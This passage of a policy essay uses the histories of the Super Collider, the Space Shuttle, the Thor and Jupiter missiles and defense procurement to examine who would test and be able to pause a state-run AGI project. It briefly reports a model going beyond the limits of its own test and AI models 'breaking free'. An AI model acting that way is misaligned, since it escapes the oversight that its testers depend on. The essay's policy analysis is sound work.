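By then its managers had also lost Congress's trust. Rezendes (1993), in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, testified that the managers had known of some cost increases for more than two years without recording them. In July 1991, for example, the contractor signed magnet contracts that exceeded the estimate by about $117 million, but it did not begin to formally recognize the difference until April 1993. An AGI laboratory that feared cancellation might similarly delay recording a worrying test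 result.

Many physicists had wanted to build at Fermilab, where the staff and much of the equipment already existed. *Tunnel Visions* (2015), a history by Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, argues that this was politically impossible for a project costing more than $5 billion. For about two years, the collider had support from the many states hoping to host it. Once the contest ended, it had a new site, an inexperienced team and only one state with a strong interest in its survival.

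### The Space Launch System

The Space Launch System, the heavy rocket that Congress ordered in 2010, had a much wider geographic base from the start. The law told NASA to use existing contracts and shuttle workers where practicable, which largely determined where the work would be done. NASA manages the rocket in Alabama, its contractors build the main stage in Louisiana and the boosters in Utah, and crews test the engines in Mississippi and launch from Florida. NASA has counted more than 1,000 suppliers in over 40 states.

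In 2022, NASA's inspector general estimated that each of the first four launches of the Space Launch System rocket would cost $4.1 billion, including the capsule and ground systems, and called that cost unsustainable. In May 2025, President Trump proposed retiring the rocket after its third flight. Two months later, the Republican-controlled Congress gave NASA $4.1 billion to build rockets for the fourth and fifth flights.

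The coalition couldn't protect every part of the program. The cancelled Artemis equipment that NASA's inspector general criticized in 2026 included a second launch tower in Florida. Jspace News' *NASA's fiscal 2026 net cost rose 4% to $24.7 billion* (2026) reports that NASA has written off $1.6 billion of work on the tower. But Congress still resists large cuts to the agency. *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith, 2026) reports that the White House requested $18.8 billion for NASA, while the Senate subcommittee recommended $24.9 billion and the House committee $24.4 billion.

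Suppliers only partly explain why the rocket survived and the collider was cancelled. The rocket also had a crewed Moon program behind it and, for its first years, no private competitor of similar size. The collider faced a recession and a deficit, and few legislators could explain its purpose. Even so, members of Congress who knew about the rocket's delays and costs kept voting for it, and many of them had contractors in their home states or districts.

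### Sites for AI data centers

The federal government has already begun to offer land for AI. In April 2025, the Energy Department listed 16 of its sites as possible locations for data centers that companies would build and run. In July it selected four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It said these sites already had energy infrastructure and were likely to get permits quickly, including for nuclear plants. The department chose the sites itself, without an outside panel like the one that screened the collider sites.

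Trump had carried all four states in 2024, compared with about half of those on the longer list. The representative for Oak Ridge, Chuck Fleischmann, also chaired the House subcommittee that funds the department. But differences between the sites could explain the result without politics. The four winners are large reservations, mostly with strong power connections, while several of the losers are research campuses near big cities. In October the Air Force offered about 3,000 acres on five bases, from California to New Jersey, on similar terms. Neither offer makes the data centers state-run, because the tenants decide what to train on them.

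Companies also hold competitions for sites. OpenAI reviewed more than 300 proposals from over 30 states for its Stargate data centers, more than the collider attracted, and in September 2025 it announced new sites in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and another Midwestern location. It didn't have to publish its scores or give every region a share. Companies mostly want cheap power, land, quick construction and low taxes, and more than 30 states offer tax breaks for data centers. Executives and governors then announce the jobs together, and the company gains a political ally in the state government.

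Unlike an agency, a company has a reason to limit favors to senators, because building in a bad location to please one wastes its shareholders' money. But when an industry builds in many states for commercial reasons, many legislators would still dislike a rule that left its buildings idle. This could make private AI development hard to pause as well.

Some legislators might want a state AGI project's offices and factories in their districts but not its data centers. A finished data center often employs only a few hundred people, and neighbors worry about water and electricity bills. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data center.

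### Survival and the ability to stop

An AGI project confined to one or two sites would be easier to guard but, like the collider, would have few defenders in Congress. Spreading it across more sites would bring more defenders but also give more people access. Suppose, for illustration, that each site holding a copy of the model has an independent 2 percent chance of a serious theft each year. The yearly chance of at least one theft would then be 2 percent with one site, 18 percent with ten, and about 40 percent with 25.

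A government could avoid some of this risk by spreading only the work that needs no access to the model. Factories in 40 states could make electrical transformers and cooling equipment while the researchers and the model stayed at one guarded site. This would work less well if a training run needed several linked data centers, because each might hold a copy of the model or a large part of it.

It would not weaken the coalition against a pause. A transformer factory loses its orders when construction stops, whether or not its workers have security clearances. A director who wanted to halt training after a bad test would have to explain the decision to legislators from every affected district, most of whom could see the lost wages but would have to take the danger on trust.

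Legislators defended the contracts for the space shuttle and its successor more firmly than the launch dates. They tolerated six years of delay to the Space Launch System, and Congress kept funding the shuttle while NASA grounded it for 32 months after the Challenger accident and 29 months after Columbia. This history suggests that a pause in an AGI project might meet little opposition from the districts if its contracts guaranteed payment during a safety halt. A private laboratory would find it harder to guarantee payment, because a long halt would reduce the revenue it uses to pay suppliers.

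Paid pauses would be expensive and would leave everything ready to restart. They also wouldn't help a government that wanted to end the project permanently, since the districts would still lose jobs when the sites closed. A law could set aside money in advance for affected workers and towns, as the government has done for some communities that lost military bases.

Europe's particle physics laboratory, CERN, shows that a concentrated project can survive without many contractors. Its Large Hadron Collider ran more than 40 percent over budget, but it used an existing site and had financial commitments from more than 20 countries. Riordan and colleagues also credit CERN's governing council, which usually works by consensus and doesn't threaten projects with termination every year. An AGI laboratory with the same protection could be more honest about delays and bad results. It would also be much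 harder for any one country's legislature to shut down.

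## Rival agencies and military uses: program histories and current disputes

Other agencies can protect a project, as Congress can, and they usually want something in return. An AGI project would attract many of them, because the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and most civilian departments could find a use for its models.

### Why agencies fight over programs

James Q. Wilson thought that agency heads often care more about autonomy than about budgets. In *Bureaucracy*, he described an autonomous agency as one with a task of its own, few rivals and few outsiders who can block its decisions. This explains why agencies sometimes turn work down, which Niskanen's model can't explain. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades, partly because he feared that dealers would bribe his agents. Wilson also expected agency heads to be wary of joint projects, since a partner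 can block their decisions too.

Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) that each organization has an "essence", meaning its dominant group's view of what the organization is for. An organization fights hardest for work close to that essence and neglects the rest. Several agencies might therefore compete to run an AGI laboratory, while few would compete to test its models.

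Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, describes government policy as the result of bargaining among officials whose views of a problem reflect the jobs they hold. The result may be a policy none of them would have chosen. Critics such as the political scientist Stephen Krasner replied that the president picks most of these officials and can overrule them.

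Nixon overruled the Pentagon in 1969 when he cancelled the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a small Air Force space station for photographing the Soviet Union. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999) recounts that Nixon made the decision with his national security adviser and budget director before Defense Secretary Melvin Laird knew the program was in danger. Laird appealed, with the Joint Chiefs of Staff behind him, and lost. Agencies probably have more influence over details that a president doesn't follow. In an AGI project, those details could include which tests a model must pass before the military gets it.

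### How the Air Force shaped the Space Shuttle

By 1970, NASA badly needed a new program. Nixon had rejected its plans for space stations and a trip to Mars, and his budget office doubted the value of sending people into space. NASA therefore argued that a reusable shuttle would save money by launching nearly everyone's satellites. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), this argument depended on 50 flights a year, and NASA could project that many only if the Defense Department used the Shuttle too.

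The Air Force was happy with its existing rockets. Grant Hansen, one of its assistant secretaries, said in the spring of 1970 that it didn't consider the Shuttle important enough to set money aside for it. It could therefore ask a high price for its support:

| | NASA's own plan | Air Force requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Crossrange (how far the Shuttle can glide to either side of its path on the way down) | 250 to 400 nautical miles | 1,100 nautical miles |
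| Payload bay | Wide enough for space station modules | 60 feet long, for spy satellites |
| Payload | 25,000 pounds to a space station | 40,000 pounds to an orbit over the poles |

The crossrange figure came from a mission in which the Air Force wanted to launch from California, pass over the Soviet Union, perhaps seize a Soviet satellite, and land back at the base after one orbit, before anyone noticed. An orbit takes about 90 minutes, during which the Earth's rotation carries the base 1,100 nautical miles east. Max Faget, NASA's chief designer at Houston, had drawn a shuttle with short, straight wings and a crossrange of only 230 nautical miles. To cover the full distance, NASA had to switch to large triangular wings, which needed much more heat protection.

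Faget resisted late in 1970, writing that NASA had no need for a bay 15 feet wide and suggesting 12. An Air Force major rejected the idea within three days. The next year, NASA asked about a bay of 12 by 40 feet. Hansen replied that 71 of the 149 military payloads in one forecast, and 129 of 232 in another, would still need a large conventional rocket, which would have ruined NASA's argument about cost.

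At a meeting in Williamsburg, Virginia, in January 1971, NASA accepted all the Air Force's main requirements for the Shuttle. Two months later, Air Force Secretary Robert Seamans told a Senate committee that he expected to recommend the Shuttle strongly if the design studies went well. But he also told Congress that he could not call it "an essential military requirement", according to NASA's *The Flight of STS-1*. The Air Force agreed to pay for its launch site in California but not for any of the Shuttle's development.

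Companies also redesign products for large customers, but those customers normally pay for the extra features and so have a reason to drop any they don't need. The Air Force had no such reason, and an intelligence agency that gave an AGI project political support instead of money could make equally expensive demands.

An agency would agree to a powerful ally's demands because the ally makes approval more likely. Suppose a program is worth 100 to the agency proposing it, with a 40 percent chance of approval alone and an 80 percent chance with the ally. Without the ally, the program's expected value to the agency is 40. If the ally's demands lower the program's value by *D*, its expected value is 0.8(100 − *D*), which is more than 40 whenever *D* is below 50. The agency would therefore give up almost half of the program's value, in safety or anything else, to double the chance of approval.

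The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that a Shuttle "designed to be all things to all people" carried greater risks than one with more realistic goals. The military requirements in particular are harder to blame. Air Force engineers had a safety argument for the triangular wing, because Faget's shuttle would have come down stalled and then dived 15,000 feet to pick up speed. Other risky choices came from the budget office's spending limit. NASA chose solid-fuel boosters largely because they were cheaper to develop, and a seal in one of them failed on Challenger.

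The Air Force never used the feature it had insisted on. It gave up its California launch site for the Shuttle after the Challenger accident, so no Shuttle ever flew the single-orbit mission. NASA benefited more from the deal. When President Carter reviewed the late and over-budget program in 1979, an important reason for keeping it was that the government needed the Shuttle to launch the satellites that would verify an arms treaty with the Soviet Union.

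Sharing a system also makes it harder to stop. In 1969, advisers to the CIA director worried that the death of one astronaut on the Manned Orbiting Laboratory would halt the reconnaissance program along with the flights. The Challenger accident later had a similar effect, leaving military satellites designed for the Shuttle without a launch vehicle. If soldiers and intelligence analysts relied on a state laboratory's model every day, their agencies would have a strong reason to oppose withdrawing it after a bad test. They would have less reason if they kept a second system, as the Air Force did when it ordered a larger Titan rocket in 1985.

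### Jupiter, Thor and the value of a rival

Niskanen wanted agencies to compete, partly because rivals would reveal each other's costs. Rivals may also reveal each other's mistakes. The 1950s contest between two American missiles is a good test of that idea.

In 1955 the Eisenhower administration let the Army develop a missile called Jupiter and the Air Force develop one called Thor. Both were to carry a nuclear warhead about 1,500 miles. In November 1956, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson ruled that the Air Force would operate all land-based missiles of that range. The Army kept working on Jupiter and campaigned to reverse the ruling. An Army colonel, John Nickerson, leaked a memorandum attacking the ruling, and the Army court-martialed him.

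The campaign gave outsiders information that the Air Force had little reason to publicize. Time reported in 1957 that Army spokesmen had seized on the failure of the Air Force's first long-range Atlas missile and on Thor's many faults. Their criticism had merit, since Thor's first four launches failed, while a Jupiter flew its full range that May.

The rivals also produced a lot of propaganda. In 1957 the Air Force's supporters published *The Great Missile Hoax* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which accused the Army of presenting every routine launch as a triumph. According to an October news report titled *U.S. Missile Programme*, the same group called accounts of the Army's success "a mishmash of half-truths" and worse. A member of Congress without technical advisers would have struggled to tell which side was right.

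Charles Wilson tried to end the contest by ordering a committee of three to merge the missiles. According to Time, two of the three were the generals in charge of the competing programs. The committee had not settled on one design when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The administration then ordered both missiles into production, so nobody used the better information from the competition to choose between them.

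The engine failures show more clearly that the Air Force was free to put its schedule ahead of safety even after a rival had found a fault. Thor and Jupiter used versions of the same Rocketdyne engine, and late in 1957 failures in its fuel pump destroyed two Jupiters. The Army stopped flying Jupiters for five months to fix the problem. The Air Force kept launching Thors, and in August 1958 a pump failure destroyed the one carrying America's first Moon probe.

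The political scientist Martin Landau made the general case for duplication in 1969. If two teams each have a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 9 percent of the time. But if they use the same methods or components, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance that both miss the flaw could be close to 30 percent.

Duplicating an AGI project would create a second dangerous system and, in some of the race models, speed up the race. Most of the benefit of duplication could come from a second team of testers instead of a second laboratory. The testers would need access to the system, a superior with no stake in its release, and the power to block that release if they found a fault.

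### Who tests frontier models in Washington

Several federal bodies already have a part in testing or controlling AI. At the end of 2026 their roles look roughly like this:

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department's testing center | Evaluates companies' frontier models for safety and capability |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the center's parent | Also grades AI models on a separate platform |
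| National Security Agency (NSA) | Has a key part in the government's voluntary testing program |
| Energy Department | Supplies nuclear weapons expertise and runs the Genesis Mission |
| Pentagon | Buys models and sets conditions for its suppliers |
| Director of national intelligence | Coordinates AI policy across the government |
| White House science office and national cyber director | Have a growing role in managing the testing center |

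The center in the Commerce Department has the clearest claim to the testing work, but it is small. NIST's other testing effort, described in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), uses exclusive data mainly to measure performance in selected areas rather than to check for danger. The Energy Department's nuclear specialists have worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have required the department to test all the most advanced models.

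The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, has been the most open about wanting more access to AI models. In August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director took this position and that he did not name the companies taking part in the voluntary program. Halperin's theory fits the NSA's interest well, because a model that can break into computers threatens the networks the agency defends but could also help it spy. For the same reason, the agency might not want the public to hear about a dangerous ability that it hoped to use.

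In October, President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force that also includes the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). The job doesn't give Clayton a laboratory, but it makes an intelligence official responsible for coordinating civilian AI policy.

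The best-documented dispute concerns the testing center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported on October 12 that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. But a Commerce official said that Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the cyber director, Sean Cairncross, six months earlier to help manage the center.

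If the second account is right, Lutnick did the opposite of what Wilson's theory of autonomy predicts. Halperin's theory may explain his behavior better, because the Commerce Department exists mainly to promote American business and has little to gain from testing that might delay an American product. Both accounts come from unnamed officials, so neither is certain. The NSA's wish for access to every model is public, but it isn't evidence that the agency is fighting Commerce over who should do the testing.

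Outsiders can't easily tell how the work is divided. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalized the month before. The same month, Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that, as of November, his administration had not said how it would monitor them. In a state-run project, moving the testers to the White House would give control of the test results to the people with the most to gain from announcing a success.

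### From "Safety" to "Security" in Britain

Britain has kept its main testing body in one place but changed its emphasis. In February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse and planned closer work with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory.

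Britain's institute stayed in the civilian technology department after it was renamed and did not become a secret military tester. It still studies how people might lose control of AI systems, and it still publishes embarrassing findings, including the August 2026 account of how Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of its own test. Its American counterpart, renamed a few months later, has stopped publishing its research. An institute with a security mission can still publish, and whether it does depends more on the ministers or officials in charge than on the mission. Britain's institute also has no frontier model of its own to protect.

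### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most serious American dispute over military AI is between the Pentagon and a supplier, Anthropic. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms in order to sell Claude for national security work, but it still barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

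The dispute then moved quickly. Many of the dates below come from the court opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts |
| February 24 | Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gives the company until February 27 to accept |
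| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| February 27 | Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally finds that Claude is a "significant supply chain risk" |
| March 6 | The Pentagon orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| August | A federal court in California rules that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech |
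| September 25 | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the Pentagon's main designation by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

During the February talks, the Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act. The 1950 law lets the president make companies accept and prioritize defense orders, and is the basis for the "DX" rating that the USCC wants for an AGI project. Lawyers disagree about whether it could force a company to supply a product on terms the company rejects. Anthropic said the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

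The Pentagon mainly argues that a company that adds its own restrictions on military use takes part of a democratic decision away from the public. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and commanders answer to both. The Pentagon also argues that a supplier might interfere with a model or dispute a use in the middle of an operation. The appeals court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, describes the central point as the military's freedom not to depend on such a supplier.

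Anthropic agreed that the government, not a company, makes military decisions, and said it had never tried to block a particular operation. It defended the first limit by arguing that current AI wasn't reliable enough to choose targets alone, and the second by arguing that the law had fallen behind. Agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

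These arguments mostly address different questions, since one can think that elected officials should decide how the army uses AI and still think that a company may decline to sell. The Pentagon could have bought from someone else, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of the deadline. The designation went further by keeping Claude out of contractors' work on Pentagon systems. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also complains that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

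As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse thinks it probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

For now, the ruling gives companies a stronger reason not to refuse. Suppose that a company puts the harm from some use at 40 and would earn 10 by allowing it. If refusal would certainly prevent the use, the company should refuse. If a rival would probably step in, leaving refusal only a one-in-five chance of preventing the use, refusing prevents an expected harm of 8 but gives up 10 in earnings. Even without a rival, the government can make refusal a net loss by adding a penalty of more than 30. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports a similar concern from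 Anthropic, that other firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon.

Anthropic refused anyway, which is evidence that a private laboratory can turn down a dangerous use despite serious consequences. But one company's decision doesn't show how often others would do the same. Anthropic also markets itself as a careful developer, so it might have lost customers and staff by giving in. Nobody outside the government knows whether the Pentagon had planned either of the forbidden uses, or whether it has since found another model for them.

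In a state-run laboratory, the "any lawful use" standard would apply almost automatically. A director who objected could resign or speak to Congress, but could not withhold the model from the government that owned it, and the president could appoint someone more willing. The public might never hear of the disagreement, whereas Anthropic's has produced two court rulings and a published dissent. Congress could reduce this difference between state-run and private laboratories by writing limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law. Those limits would bind the Pentagon whoever built the model, and would be consistent with its argument that elected officials should set the rules.

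## Contractors' influence: procurement and employment data

Even a laboratory staffed entirely by civil servants would buy its chips and cloud computing from a few companies, and it would probably license models and borrow engineers from them too. The Genesis Mission already has an industry consortium. Suppliers would bring the profit motive into a state-run project. Its effect on safety would depend largely on whether the government could replace a supplier or check its work.

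### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries generally get the regulation they want and that it mainly benefits them. A favorable rule can be worth a lot to each of a few firms, but it costs each member of the public too little to be worth fighting. Economists call the result capture. Stigler also thought researchers could infer a policy's real purpose from who benefited.

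Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider this standard of proof much too loose, because almost any policy makes somebody richer. They define capture as regulation being repeatedly turned away from the public interest and toward an industry's interest by the intent and action of the industry itself. In their view, anyone alleging capture should first set out an account of the public interest that evidence could refute. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

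The test for capture was meant for regulators, but it also applies to an agency that buys from an industry. Suppose a state laboratory cuts its testing from six weeks to two, which means a supplier gets paid a month earlier. To prove capture, a critic would have to show that the lost month of testing mattered and that the supplier had pushed for the cut. If the laboratory made the cut to meet a president's deadline, it would not be capture, even though the supplier benefited.

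Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases. It would miss more in a classified project, where outsiders couldn't read the letters and meeting notes that might prove intent. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces regulation's benefit. They expect weak capture to be common. A testing office that softened its reports to please a supplier might be weakly captured and still be worth having.

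### Fewer defense contractors

The defense industry is an example of a government depending on a few suppliers. According to the U.S. Air Force's *DOD Report*, which summarizes a 2022 Pentagon study, the number of prime contractors in aerospace and defense has fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s. At a 1993 dinner later called the "last supper", Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told executives to expect budget cuts and urged them to merge. Accounts of the consolidation usually begin with this dinner, but *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) argues that other trends and choices mattered at least as much.

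Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, measured how the mergers affected Pentagon contracts. Between 1990 and 2000, the five largest contractors' share of contract spending rose from 21.7 to 31.3 percent. The same merger could greatly reduce competition in one product market, such as guided missiles, and hardly affect another, depending on what the two firms had sold before. Carril and Duggan used these differences to compare 97 markets from 1985 to 2001.

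The study's measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. Two firms with 10 percent each contribute 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and if they merge they contribute 0.2² = 0.04, an increase of 0.02. An increase of that size raised the share of dollars that the Pentagon awarded without competition or after a single bid by 7 percentage points, and the share it awarded through cost-plus contracts, which repay the contractor's costs and add a fee, by 5 points.

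The mergers did not significantly raise the Pentagon's costs. Carril and Duggan infer that a buyer that is often the only customer can hold prices down even when few sellers are left. Their main data don't include the quantities the Pentagon bought, so they checked the cost result against cost reports from major weapons programs. They did not measure safety.

In Hart and colleagues' ownership model, a contractor takes shortcuts because it keeps the savings. Under a cost-plus contract it keeps little or nothing, so the shift toward such contracts that Carril and Duggan found might even make a supplier more willing to test thoroughly. But when a supplier has fewer rivals, the government has less power to dismiss it for testing badly. AI companies have millions of other customers, so the government has less power over them than over a missile maker. If the project spent trillions of dollars,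 as Aschenbrenner expects, the government would regain some of that power.

### Former officials on contractors' payrolls

An official who hopes to work for a supplier one day has a reason to treat it gently. In *Post-Government Employment Restrictions*, GAO found that 14 large contractors employed 37,032 people in 2019 who had left the Defense Department from 2014 through 2019. Of these, 1,718 were former senior or acquisition officials, the group with the most influence over contracts. The contractors employed 1.7 percent of the senior and acquisition officials who had left, compared with 2.5 percent of the other staff who had left.

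GAO based its count on tax records, which can reveal former officials whom contractors don't report. In an earlier GAO review, contractors reported employing 1,263 former officials in 2006, while tax records showed 2,435.

Such counts can't show why the companies hired former officials. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) uses the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 firms between 2000 and 2018 to investigate the reasons. A firm's contracts with an official's agency should increase before the move if the job is a reward for past favors, and afterward if the firm hired the official for expertise or contacts.

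Firms that hired someone who had left an agency within the previous two years were 74 to 87 percent more likely to win a contract from that agency in a given year after the hire than they had been three or more years before it. Firms that hired people who had left longer ago got no such benefit, which suggests that the benefit came from current knowledge and contacts.

However, firms were also 75 percent more likely to win a contract in the year before the hire, as the favors theory predicts. Emery and Faccio give this less weight because the increase was no larger for firms that hired the most powerful officials, such as presidential appointees, and because a firm may hire someone to help carry out a contract it has just won. The timing therefore fits the expertise theory better but doesn't rule out favors. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official, did Boeing such a favor. She went to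 prison after inflating the price of an aircraft lease before she joined the company.

The expertise that firms gain by hiring former officials can also cost the public money. After such a hire, firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate a contract, and the price increases they obtained were 24 percent larger. This happened mostly in simpler contracts, so the difficulty of the work doesn't explain it. In *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025), Emery and Faccio put the extra cost at nearly $30 billion over the period studied. A former official could similarly tell an AI supplier which safety documents an agency's reviewers read closely and which they only file.

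### How a laboratory's operator earns its fee

At a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the government repays the operator's costs and adds a fee, which is the operator's profit. A fixed fee stays the same whatever the results, while an award fee depends on how the agency grades the year's work. Good grades can also earn the operator extra years on the contract, called award terms. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists an award-fee contract for Lawrence Livermore and a mix of fixed and award fees for Los Alamos, both nuclear weapons laboratories.

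The department used all of these levers after a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst underground in February 2014, the accident that also led to New Mexico's penalties. The Project On Government Oversight's *Nuclear Contractor's Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent* describes the laboratory's operator as a for-profit partnership that included the University of California. The operator could have earned $63.4 million in fees that year. The department paid it $6.25 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015).

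Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *More WIPP Fallout* puts the fixed part of the fee at $17 million, so the department evidently cut even the "fixed" fee. The department also refused a one-year extension that had been routine and took back one it had already granted. The next year's grade for operations was only "satisfactory", too low to earn another year. Tabirian reported in *Los Alamos Lab Tripped Up by Another Hazardous Year* that the operator would therefore lose a contract worth $2 billion a year at the end of September 2017. The University of California lost less than this suggests, because it is also a partner in the company that now runs the laboratory.

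The penalty was severe, but it followed a visible accident. The clause the department invoked applied to damage or cleanup costs above $2.5 million. A similar clause might make an AI laboratory's operator fear a penalty if a model were stolen, but it would not penalize a careless test that happened to cause no harm.

A fee for meeting milestones can work against such penalties. Suppose that $10 million of an operator's fee depends on finishing a model by September 30, and that another month of testing would miss the date but lower the chance of a serious accident by 2 percentage points. If an accident would cost the operator $57 million in fees, as at Los Alamos, the extra month would save it an expected $1.14 million, less than the $10 million it would lose, so it would skip the tests. If the accident would do $5 billion of harm to the public, the extra month would prevent an expected $100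 million of that harm.

Contract extensions could change the operator's decision. If an accident would also cost it ten more years of fees at $50 million a year, the month of testing would save it an expected $11.14 million, slightly more than the milestone pays. But this incentive works only if the operator believes the government would replace it. The Energy Department could find another operator for Los Alamos, while a government that depended on one AI company might have nobody else to hire. It would be simpler not to attach a fee to the completion date, or to pay the fee only after independent testers had approved the model.

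### Contracts with frontier AI companies

The Pentagon has become a significant customer of the frontier AI companies. On July 14, 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. By May 2026, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had agreed to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic was not among them because of its dispute with the Pentagon. In August, the department gave staff who could already use Google's chatbot access to xAI's and OpenAI's as well (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

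The Intercept sued for the 2025 contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that, besides selling software, the companies advise the Pentagon on its frontier AI strategy and forecast the risks of their own upcoming models. In return for the advice, they can receive briefings on military missions and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. A February 2026 amendment lets OpenAI place its engineers with military commands.

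Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this self-assessment is a conflict of interest. She thinks the companies' forecasts have favored risks that serve their own interests, such as an AI arms race. The Pentagon has a fair reason to ask the companies, since nobody else knows as much about their future models, but forecasts that help it avoid surprises can also help the companies sell those models.

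People also move in both directions between government and AI companies. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, went to Anthropic in 2025. Going the other way, Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024. In June 2025, a month before the Pentagon's awards, the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil.

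These contracts and appointments give the companies opportunities to influence policy, and the companies have tried to use them. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes companies pitching ideas in August to keep receiving federal contracts while the White House worked with them on secret safety measures. This is evidence that the companies acted, but Carpenter and Moss's test also requires evidence that their actions moved a particular safety policy away from the public interest.

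In one documented case, the pressure to weaken a safeguard came from the government. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Justice Department's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whether or not the wording was in the signed contract, the Pentagon wanted a model that would refuse less often.

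Public pressure can also change these contracts. In March 2026, after a backlash over domestic surveillance, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to add protections to their deal, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Who can check a supplier's model

When DefenseScoop asked in 2025 how the Pentagon had vetted the four companies' models before awarding the contracts, an official replied only that the department used "risk management practices". In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf pointed out that the department had recently halved its operational testing office, which judges whether new weapons work before the Pentagon relies on them.

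Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's first joint AI center, told DefenseScoop that the government needed the companies' test results and the ability to run its own tests. He thought the government could do much more with a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Anthropic said it did not share its weights.

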